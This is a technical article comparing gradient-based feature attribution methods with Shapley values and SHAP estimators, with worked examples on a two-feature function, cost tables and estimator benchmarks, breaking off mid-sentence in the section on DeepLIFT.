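# Gradient-based explanations compared with Shapley values, and whether cheap explanations can be tuned to match costly ones

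## What feature attributions are and what they cost

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a number for its share in the result. Many users get these numbers from SHAP, a framework that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. For a general model, computing SHAP values requires running the model many times on altered copies of the input.

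Computing Shapley values is not very difficult for a small model on a table of customer data. It is harder for a large network, where someone who wants a SHAP-like explanation for every prediction has enough compute for only the prediction and perhaps one or two backward passes. Gradient-based methods can run within that limit. The practical questions are whether their scores can stand in for Shapley values, either as they are or after some tuning, and whether Shapley values are worth matching.

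### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

A model f turns d numbers, the features, into one number, the model output. A classifier produces one score per class, so explaining its prediction requires choosing a class first. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the chosen class's score as the model output, taken before the network's last step converts scores into probabilities. The explained input is the input whose prediction we want to explain.

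An attribution also needs something to compare that input with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that gives each feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. They use a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Most networks have no setting for an absent feature, so the baseline supplies a value in its place. Sundararajan and his co-authors use a black image for image models and, for text models, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. Sarpong and Commey list other choices, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and random draws from the training data. They also warn that black pixels are themselves features of an image, so a black baseline is not a neutral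 stand-in for absence. According to its documentation, SHAP uses a whole background dataset as the baseline, giving a missing feature the values it has in the background rows and averaging the resulting outputs.

A function of two features is enough to show the difficulty, and it will serve as the running example:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

The output is 1 + 1·4 = 5 at the explained input, (1, 2), and 0 at the baseline, (0, 0). How should we divide the 5 between the two features?

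With two features, there are only four mixtures of input and baseline. The output is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0), 0 at (0, 2) and 5 at (1, 2). Changing x₁ alone from its baseline adds 1, and changing x₂ alone adds nothing. The other 4 appears only when both features change. The function does not determine how to divide that 4. One could split it equally, since neither feature produces any of it alone, or give x₂ a larger part, since x₂ is squared in the formula.

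Changing the baseline changes what the attributions explain, even though the model and the prediction stay the same. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output there is 1, which leaves only 4 units to explain. Only x₂ differs between this baseline and the input, so x₂ would reasonably get all 4.

An obvious way to score a feature is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input (or part of the network) and measuring the change in the output. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, a documentation page of Facebook's open-source attribution library, describes the usual form, in which each feature in turn is set to its baseline value, most often zero, while the others stay as they are. In the running example, ablating x₁ lowers the output from 5 to 0, and ablating x₂ lowers it from 5 to 1. The drops of 5 and 4 correctly measure the effect of removing each feature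 alone, but they add up to 9 when the output was only 5, because the 4 units that depend on both features are counted twice.

Attributions satisfy completeness if they sum to the output at the explained input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider this property most useful where the size of the output matters and not just the top label, as in a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. Completeness is a weak requirement, though, because it fixes only the total and not each feature's share. In the running example, (5, 0), (0, 5) and even (10, −5) all satisfy it. Shapley methods and the better gradient methods can therefore both satisfy completeness while disagreeing about every feature.

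### Forward and backward passes

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple operations, mostly multiplications, additions and a few fixed nonlinear functions. A forward pass runs this program once, from input to output, and counts as one model evaluation.

The gradient lists the output's rate of change for each feature, which is how fast the output rises if that feature rises by a very small amount and the others stay fixed. The naive way to find it is to nudge the features one at a time, which takes n + 1 runs for n features. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that the result is inexact because very small nudges increase the rounding error and larger ones increase the approximation error.

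A backward pass does the job exactly and for all features together. In the running example the forward pass has three steps. It squares x₂ to get 4, multiplies by x₁ to get 4 again, and adds x₁ to get 5. The backward pass goes through the same steps in reverse order and applies the chain rule of calculus at each:

- The last step was an addition. The output therefore changes one for one with the product x₁·x₂², and one for one with the x₁ that stands alone.
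- The step before multiplied x₁ by 4. This gives x₁ another rate of 4, for a total of 5, and gives the square x₂² a rate equal to x₁, which is 1.
- The first step squared x₂. The rate of a square is twice the number, so x₂ gets 2·2·1 = 4.

So the gradient at (1, 2) is (5, 4). As a check, raising x₁ to 1.01 raises the output by 0.05, and raising x₂ to 2.01 raises it by about 0.04.

These numbers equal the two ablation drops only because of the values in the example. At x₂ = 3, the drop from ablating x₂ would be 9 and the rate would be 6. Ablation moves a feature all the way to the baseline, while a gradient describes an arbitrarily small step from the current input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) makes this the main objection to using the plain gradient as an attribution, since on a highly nonlinear function the gradient carries only local information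 and does not help to find a feature's marginal contribution.

The gradient is attractive because it takes little computation. Each step of the backward pass takes about as much as the forward step it reverses. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the computation for a complete gradient at less than 6 times that of evaluating the function, and typically 2 to 3 times. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a higher figure, "often about 4 to 5". The factor does not grow with the number of inputs, so computing the rates of change for all the pixels in a million-pixel image takes only as much computation as a handful of runs of the network.

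The backward pass requires extra memory and access to the inside of the network. In the example, it needed the intermediate values from the forward pass (the 4, the 1 and the 2), so the computer has to store them. In the worst case this storage grows in proportion to the number of operations, which for a large network can be a tighter limit than time. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can't run a backward pass, but can still compute ablations and Shapley values.

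### The cost in model evaluations

The attributions that need the least computation take one forward and one backward pass. They include the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses its own rules to send the output back through the layers. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that these rules add some overhead, but that the total in its experiments stayed within an order of magnitude of the original computation.

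Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the straight line between baseline and input, and needs one gradient for each point it samples. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 points were enough to get within 5% of the exact integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Completeness provides a check, because scores that do not add up to roughly the right total show that too few points were used. Captum's *Layer Attribution*, which covers versions of the method for a network's inner layers, gives a default of 50 points.

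Shapley methods need more model runs as the number of features grows. A Shapley value is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features can be added to the baseline. Following one order means starting at the baseline, switching the features to their actual values one at a time, and running the model after each switch, which takes d runs for d features. All orders share the baseline run, so m sampled orders take m·d + 1 runs. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* uses 25 orders by default, or 501 runs for 20 features. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the example Sundararajan and his co-authors used against the method, each order takes 10,000 runs.

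Sampling also leaves noise in the scores. The variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. Kernel SHAP, the regression method from the 2017 SHAP paper, reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs. Its default in the SHAP documentation is 2·d + 2,048 runs per prediction for d features.

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every coalition, that is, every subset of features that can be present while the rest are absent. Each feature is either present or absent, so d features give 2ᵈ coalitions. That is 1,048,576 for 20 features, and each additional feature doubles the number. Going through every order of the features separately would take far more runs, about 5·10¹⁹ for 20 features, because different orders repeat many of the same coalitions. Sarpong and Commey call exact computation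 generally infeasible above 20 features.

The table puts these costs in one unit. It counts a gradient as 2 to 5 evaluations and assumes a single baseline.

| Computation | Evaluations | 20 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 50 gradients | 100 to 250 | 100 to 250 |
| Ablation, one feature at a time | d + 1 | 21 | 10,001 |
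| Kernel SHAP, default setting | 2d + 2,048 | 2,088 | 22,048 |
| Shapley values from 25 sampled orders | 25d + 1 | 501 | 250,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 to the power d | 1,048,576 | a number with 3,011 digits |

Suppose a forward pass takes a tenth of a second. Explaining one prediction then takes up to half a second with a gradient and 10 to 25 seconds with Integrated Gradients. For 10,000 features, Kernel SHAP takes 37 minutes with its default settings, and using 25 sampled feature orders takes almost seven hours. Computing exact Shapley values takes 29 hours for 20 features and more than three years for 30. Running many altered inputs in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

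For 20 features, the case for a faster substitute is not especially strong, because 25 sampled orders take only a few times as much compute as Integrated Gradients. The gap grows with the number of features, but a user can narrow it by grouping them. If the 10,000 pixels are grouped into 100 square patches, 25 orders take 2,501 model runs, but the user gets one score per patch instead of one per pixel.

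A background dataset, by contrast, increases the number of model runs. With 100 background rows, each coalition takes 100 runs, one per row, so the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or a short summary of the data for larger problems. Gradient methods also need more computation when they use many baselines. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes versions for neural networks that approximate Shapley values by averaging over many baselines. Done in full, 50 points for each of 100 baselines would take 5,000 gradients.

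### Two ways to imitate a costly explanation

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 distinct algorithms and sorts them by how they remove a feature's information and how they estimate the result. The removal method changes what the scores mean, while the estimation method mainly affects the error and the amount of compute needed. Anyone who wants a fast gradient-based method to reproduce SHAP-like scores therefore has to specify the model output, baseline and removal rule of the target explanation, which is the slower attribution being approximated. If the fast method uses a different baseline, that alone may explain a mismatch between the two sets of scores.

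"Imitating" the target can then mean two rather different things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

One approach is to keep the faster method and adjust its settings, such as the baseline, the number of points on the line, or the rule each layer uses to pass its score back. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) is an early example that derives a propagation formula from Shapley values. The formula resembles standard LRP, except that it spreads each neuron's constant term, its bias, evenly over the neuron's inputs. The derivation assumes that neuron activations are independent of one another, which is generally false across layers, and the paper calls the result "only a crude approximation" for deep networks. The formula still needs only one backward pass and computes every score from the network's own weights and activations. However, a method with a few settings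 can only produce the scores those settings allow, which may not include the target scores.

The other is to train a new model, a learned explainer, that takes the input and outputs the scores directly. Training may take a great many runs of the original network, but each explanation afterwards takes only one forward pass through the explainer, so this approach saves computation only over many predictions. Sarpong and Commey describe a forerunner by Dabkowski and Gal, who trained a network to predict which parts of an image matter for a class. Its target was an optimal mask over the image, not a Shapley value, but it too produces explanations almost instantly and requires somebody to verify that the second model is valid.

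## Shapley values and how SHAP estimates them

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 for games in which groups of players earn a joint payoff. In a model, the features are the players, and a coalition's payoff is the model's output when only the features in that coalition are present. The value function v gives this payoff for every coalition. The running example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂², with (1, 2) as the explained input and (0, 0) as the baseline. Its values are v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(1,2) = 5.

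### The formula

Switching on x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding x₂ then raises it to 5, so x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 4. In the reverse order, x₂ contributes nothing and x₁ contributes 5. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

With d features there are d! orders, and many of them repeat the same comparison. Grouping the repeats gives the usual formula for the share of feature i:

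φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference at the end is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, because those members can be ordered in |S|! ways and the features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways.

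*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players. Alone they earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 when arriving first, 7 when arriving second after either of the others, and 2 when arriving last. The weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for each way of arriving second and 1/3 for arriving last, so player 1's Shapley value is 32/6, or about 5.3. The values for players 2 and 3 are about 8.3 and 11.3.

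Every coalition size has the same total weight, which is one third in this game. With 20 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, while the 92,378 coalitions of nine features share a total weight of 1/20. A model run on a very small or very large coalition therefore gets far more weight than a run on a medium-sized one, and most estimators exploit this.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses another equivalent form, due to John Harsanyi, for computation. This form expresses the value function as a sum of effects, each of which appears only when every feature in a particular group is present, and divides each effect equally among the features in its group. The running example has an effect of 1 for x₁ alone and an effect of 4 for the pair. The earlier question was how to divide the 4, and the Shapley value gives half to each feature.

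### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

The usual argument for this rule rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. For attributions this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two features get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.
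- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four properties. The running example illustrates why. Its value function v is the sum of two simpler ones, the first equal to 1 whenever x₁ is present and the second equal to 4 only when both features are present. In the first, x₂ is a dummy and gets 0, so by efficiency x₁ gets 1. In the second, the features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 2. By linearity, the four properties therefore require totals of 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

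The theorem applies only to rules that use v alone. The model x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂ would give the same v, since both formulas equal 0, 1, 0 and 5 at the four mixtures of input and baseline. No Shapley method with this baseline can therefore distinguish the two models at this input. Integrated Gradients can, but the theorem does not apply to it because it also uses the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input.

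The theorem also takes v as given, as it would be in a game with defined payoffs. A model has no built-in rule for running on only some of its inputs, so somebody has to choose one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found so many different choices in the literature that they considered the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of any one of them. That is a fair criticism of how people cite the theorem, but the theorem still holds for each value function separately.

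### Three value functions

The simplest choice is one fixed baseline, as in the running example so far. The resulting shares are baseline Shapley values.

Another choice is to average over a background dataset, as the SHAP software does, so that v(S) is the mean output over the dataset's rows. The results are called marginal, interventional or random-baseline Shapley values, among other names. They equal the average of the baseline Shapley values over the rows.

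The conditional expectation also uses data. To find v(S), we average the model's output over only the rows that match the explained input on the features in S.

The three differ on a dataset of only three rows, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), with the same model and explained input as before.

| Value function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
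| Average over background data | 2 | 7/3 | 10/3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional expectation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The more important feature is x₁ in the top row and x₂ in the other two. All three pairs are exact Shapley values, and each satisfies the axioms for its own value function. So "the SHAP value of x₁" has no definite meaning until we know which value function and data produced it. According to Chen and colleagues, even the 2017 SHAP paper used two value functions. It defined the value function as the conditional expectation, but suggested the average over background data instead because the conditional expectation is hard to compute.

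With a fixed baseline, a feature's share can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that takes gender as one of its inputs, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets a share of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the model's prediction for each person is the same under both codings. Averaging over background data avoids this problem but requires running the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as (0, 2) in the earlier example.

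The conditional expectation keeps inputs realistic but is difficult to estimate, because exact matches are rare in the data. Few people in any dataset, for example, are exactly 5.879 feet tall. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value of the explained input is unique in the data, each non-empty coalition matches only that input. The first feature in any order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. Practitioners therefore accept near matches or train another model to predict the conditional expectation, and different ways of doing this give different shares. The conditional version can also give credit to features that the model never uses.

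### Sampling orders

With more than about 20 features, most users have to estimate Shapley values. The most direct method, proposed by Castro and colleagues in 2009, averages each feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of orders. The contributions along any one order sum to v of the full coalition minus v(∅), so the estimate satisfies completeness even after a single order. The values for individual features can still be far off. In the running example, a single order gives either (1, 4) or (5, 0), while the exact Shapley values are (3, 2).

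Following each random order with its reverse reduces this noise. If two features have a joint effect, the one that comes later in the order is credited with all of it, and in the reverse order the other is. Averaging the two orders splits the effect equally, as the Shapley value requires. Two runs through the features therefore give exact Shapley values when no effect involves more than two features.

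### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. If the value function were additive, so that feature i always added the same amount βᵢ to any coalition, these amounts would be the Shapley values. Real value functions are rarely additive, so the method finds the additive function closest to v by minimising

Σ W(S) · ( v(S) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢ )²

where the outer sum runs over coalitions and the inner one over the features in S. The kernel W sets how much each coalition counts:

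W(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. With four features, a coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and a coalition of two has a weight of 1/8. The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In practice, this means the fit must match v exactly for those two coalitions, which guarantees completeness.

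With this kernel and all coalitions included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, a theorem that Fumagalli and colleagues trace to Charnes and co-authors in 1988. In the running example, the constraints are β₀ = 0 and β₁ + β₂ = 5, and minimising (1 − β₁)² + (0 − β₂)² under them gives β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 2. These are the Shapley values even though the additive function fits v poorly, predicting 3 for v(1) and 2 for v(2) when the true values are 1 and 0.

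Kernel SHAP saves computation by solving the same regression on a sample of coalitions. It draws the coalitions with probabilities that follow the kernel, runs the model on each, and fits the coefficients. Every run helps determine all d coefficients, whereas in order sampling a run is used only in the marginal contributions of the feature just added and the one added next. The results are approximate, but they converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows.

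### Why trees are easy

Shapley values can be computed exactly for decision trees, without sampling. Suppose the model is the sum of two trees. One outputs 1 if x₁ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The other outputs 4 if x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. These trees match the running example at all four mixtures of input and baseline. The leaf with value 1 depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets the whole 1. A mixture reaches the leaf with value 4 only if both features come from the explained input, so they split the 4 equally. Adding the contributions from both leaves gives 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

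TreeSHAP works in the same way on large ensembles. A mixture of input and baseline reaches a given leaf only if p particular features come from the explained input and n others come from the baseline. For a leaf with value c, each of the p features gets c·(p − 1)!·n!/(p + n)!, and each of the n features gets −c·p!·(n − 1)!/(p + n)!. Only the features on the path to the leaf matter, and because Shapley values are linear, the algorithm can add the results over leaves, trees and baselines. Chen and colleagues report that this version, Interventional TreeSHAP, takes time linear in the size of the model and the number of baselines. Another version, Path-dependent TreeSHAP, estimates the conditional expectation from how many training examples took each branch, which makes it fast but biased.

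Shares are even easier to compute for linear models, where the share of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean over the baselines.

No comparable algorithm exists for neural networks in general. Computing Shapley values is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works for every model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists models that have special algorithms, such as trees, linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, and describes exact computation as generally feasible only where a model has structure to exploit. In an ordinary network, each neuron typically mixes many inputs before a nonlinear step, and the output can't be separated into parts that each depend on only a few features.

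Shapley Explanation Networks, or ShapNets, limit each hidden node to a few inputs, typically two to four, and compute Shapley values node by node. Chen and colleagues report that the results are exact only when the network has a single hidden layer, and that such shallow networks predict less accurately than other deep models. Deeper ShapNets predict better, but their explanations are approximate, as are those of DeepSHAP, which passes attributions back through an ordinary network.

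### How sampling error falls

Sampling estimators can be tested on trees, where Shapley values can be computed exactly. Chen and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 trees on three datasets, computed the exact baseline Shapley values, and compared them with 100 repeated estimates from each method. The table gives the variance of the estimates at 10,000 sampled coalitions, which accounts for nearly all of the error. The units differ between datasets, so variances are comparable only within a column. "Paired" methods match each sample with its complement or reverse, and "adaptive" methods take more samples for features with noisier contributions.

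| Estimator | Diabetes, 10 features | Mortality, 79 features | Blog comments, 280 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled orders | 1.14 | 0.0161 | 2,660 |
| Sampled orders, paired | 1.08 | 0.0028 | 886 |
| Sampling per feature, adaptive | 2.10 | 0.0098 | 680 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.79 | 0.0171 | 10,601 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 0.60 | 0.0021 | 820 |

As expected, the variance of every method here fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples. On the diabetes data, the variance of paired Kernel SHAP fell from 6.4 at 1,000 samples to 0.60 at 10,000 and 0.06 at 100,000.

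Pairing made little difference with 10 features but cut Kernel SHAP's variance by a factor of 8 with 79 features and 13 with 280. Without pairing, Kernel SHAP was no better than sampled orders on the larger datasets and was about four times worse on the blog data. Even with pairing, Kernel SHAP can fail if it has too few samples. On the blog data, its variance was above 500 million with 500 samples, compared with about 14,000 with 1,000 samples, probably because 500 coalitions in complementary pairs give only about 250 independent equations for 280 unknown shares.

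### Estimators that need fewer runs

These figures are from 2022, and newer methods do better. Much of the progress comes from understanding why pairing helps. For two features, the formula for the share of x₁ rearranges to ½([v(1) − v(2)] + [v(1,2) − v(∅)]). Each bracket compares a coalition with its complement, so adding 100 to both v(1) and v(2) would not change the shares. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, in general, Shapley values depend only on the differences between complementary coalitions, which they call the odd component of the value function. Pairing helps because it cancels out the rest of the function.

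Their estimator, OddSHAP, runs the model on paired coalitions and fits a quick tree model to the results to find which groups of features have large joint effects. It then repeats the Kernel SHAP regression with extra terms for those groups, keeping only the terms that belong to the odd component. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with ten other estimators on eight value functions, with about 100 model runs per feature, and OddSHAP had the best average rank. On crime data with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for LeverageSHAP (an improved Kernel SHAP) and 2.7 for sampled orders.

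Six of the eight value functions came from tree models, which probably suits a method that uses trees to look for interactions. On the two neural networks, an image classifier with 16 patches and a sentiment classifier with 14 tokens, RegressionMSR, another recent method, was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP. Both had errors roughly 10 to 20 times smaller than sampled orders, which would need about that many times more runs to match their accuracy. A method that ignores all joint effects of five or more features did very well on most of the tree models but badly on both networks, and Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that such effects are negligible in the trees but not in the networks.

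All of these methods decide which coalitions to sample before seeing any results. ShapleyOG (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses them as results come in. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for untried coalitions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs the network on the pair of coalitions expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. On 15 value functions with 13 to 111 features, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs and matched OddSHAP's accuracy with up to about half as many runs. Other estimators beat it on a few of the small problems.

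Choosing coalitions well adds time. With 111 features, it took about a minute for 2,048 model runs and about 15 minutes for 8,192. Rundel and colleagues found that OddSHAP reached the same accuracy faster when a model run took 0.01 seconds, while ShapleyOG was faster when a run took 0.1 seconds or more.

These methods still need far more computation than a gradient. In its standard setting, OddSHAP needs more than 10 runs per feature before it can include any joint effects, which comes to over 100,000 runs for an image with 10,000 pixels. Rundel and colleagues showed that their calculations remain feasible with 1,024 features, but they leave open whether the gain in accuracy holds for very large problems.

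### Language models

For language models, the user also has to decide what counts as a feature. In *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), the players can be tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), whole sentences or concepts. An absent player is left out of the prompt, and the empty prompt is the baseline.

If the model is a classifier, as in the sentiment example with 14 tokens, each coalition takes one forward pass, so running all 16,384 coalitions is feasible. A model that writes answers takes roughly one forward pass for every token it writes, so each coalition requires more computation. Its output is also text, whereas the Shapley formula requires a number. Naudot and colleagues get this number by using a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, then measuring how similar the answer to the shortened prompt is to the answer to the full prompt.

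The number of model calls depends on the method. For n players, applying the formula separately to each player takes n·2ⁿ calls, or 10,240 for ten players. Storing and reusing each answer reduces this to 2ⁿ, or 1,024. A sliding window reduces it further by computing Shapley values only within a few neighbouring players at a time while all the others stay in the prompt. With a window of three, ten players take at most 64 calls. As with ablation, the shares then no longer satisfy completeness, because effects that involve players outside the window are counted more than once.

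Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. The value of v(S) may then differ between the places where the formula adds it and where it subtracts it, so the shares may not add up as completeness requires. Stored answers also solve this problem, because using one per coalition restores completeness, but they hide from the user how much the answers vary.

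Naudot and colleagues tested these variants on lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, asking GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. The method with stored answers agreed most consistently with the full computation, followed by the sliding window and then by removing one symptom at a time. The test is small and does not show how well the shortcuts work on long prompts.

The choice of players affects the running time more than any of these refinements do. With 25 sampled orders, a 1,000-token prompt takes 25,001 calls if each token is a player, which is almost 35 hours at five seconds per call. If the prompt has 20 sentences and each sentence is a player, it takes 501 calls, or about 42 minutes.

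## Explanations computed by backpropagation

A backpropagation-based attribution starts at the output and works back to the inputs, carrying either the gradient or a modified version of it. The simplest is the gradient itself:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂², the gradient at the input (1, 2) is (5, 4). Image researchers often take the absolute value of the gradient for each pixel and display the results as a picture called a saliency map. Small changes to the brightest pixels would affect the output most. This helps someone who wants to change the prediction, but it does not show how much each pixel contributed to it.

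*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds $10 to the final capital if it goes into the second investment and $1.05 if it goes into the first. But if the investor puts in $100,000 and $1,000 respectively, the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. These amounts come from multiplying each component of the gradient by the value of its feature.

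### Gradient × input

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model without a constant term, these products add up to the output. For other models, each product is what the feature would have contributed if the output had changed at its current rate as the feature moved from zero to its present value. In the running example the products are (5, 8), which sum to 13 although the output is only 5. The method counts the 4 units from x₁·x₂² three times, once for x₁ and twice for x₂, because x₂ is squared.

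Multiplying the gradient by the input also implicitly sets a baseline of zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. A feature whose value is zero always gets a score of zero, so the method never identifies a black pixel as important.

A more serious problem is saturation. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, all of it due to x, but the gradient is 0. Both the plain gradient and gradient × input therefore attribute none of the output to x.

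The opposite error, overstating an input's contribution, occurs at thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues consider ReLU(x − 10), which is zero until x reaches 10. Just below the threshold, gradient × input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.01 the gradient is 1, so the score is 10.01, even though the output is only 0.01.

Ablation can fail on saturated functions too. If the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and both features are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives both features zero attribution. Their Shapley values are 1/2 each, because Shapley values also count what a feature adds when the other is absent.

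### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients repairs saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline b to the explained input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α·(x − b) ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from b to x. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

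In the running example, the points on the line are (α, 2α). The rate for x₁ is 1 + x₂², which equals 1 + 4α² on the line and averages 7/3. The rate for x₂ is 2·x₁·x₂, which equals 4α² on the line and averages 4/3. Multiplying these averages by the distances of 1 and 2 gives attributions of 7/3 and 8/3, which sum to 5.

The scores always satisfy completeness. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of the features' separate contributions. Adding up each feature's contributions along the line gives its score, so the scores sum to the total change in the output. Each score is the part of that change that came through one feature as all the features moved together, in proportion, from the baseline.

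The same argument works for any smooth path between the two points, but different paths give the features different shares. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values.

If the input is the only point we sample on the line and the baseline is zero, we get gradient × input again. In the running example, 50 evenly spaced points ending at the input give a total of 5.12. Using the midpoints of 10 equal intervals instead gives 4.99, so the placement of the points can matter more than their number.

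### Expected gradients

The result still depends on a single baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace it with random rows x′ from a dataset:

φᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α·(x − x′) )

Expected gradients, which software libraries offer in versions named GradientSHAP, averages over random draws. Each draw takes a random baseline and a random point on the line between it and the input, and needs one gradient. As the number of draws grows, the result approaches the average of Integrated Gradients over all the baselines, so it explains how the prediction differs from the average prediction on the data.

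In the earlier dataset, the baselines are the rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the explained input is (1, 2). Integrated Gradients gives (7/3, 8/3) for the first baseline, (0, 4) for the second, which differs from the input only in x₂, and (0, 0) for the third, which is the input itself. These average to (7/9, 20/9), which sums to 3, the difference between the input's output of 5 and the baselines' average output of 2. The Shapley values for the same background data were (1, 2).

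Completeness holds only on average over the draws. With (0, 0) as the baseline, a single draw can give a total anywhere from 1 to 13. Erion and colleagues used one draw per example when they trained networks to have smoother or sparser attributions, because the noise averages out over many training steps. For the attribution maps they show, they used 100 draws per image, which takes far fewer gradients than a full run of Integrated Gradients for each baseline.

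They also compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how the output changes when important features are kept or removed. Expected gradients scored higher than Integrated Gradients on 17 of them, but usually by only a few percent. The plain gradient did little better than random scores on the measures that depend on the sign of a feature's contribution. This is expected, because a feature with a positive gradient lowers the output when its value is below the baseline.

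### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, gets much of the benefit of following a path from the baseline to the input without computing gradients along it. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, records every neuron's value each time, and then explains the differences in one backward pass. A user can store the baseline values and reuse them for other predictions.

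Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, its bias, and then applies a nonlinear function h such as ReLU. The weighted sum is easy to explain, because a change of Δa in an input with weight w changes the sum by w·Δa. For the nonlinear step, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the average slope between the baseline value z⁰ and the actual value z:

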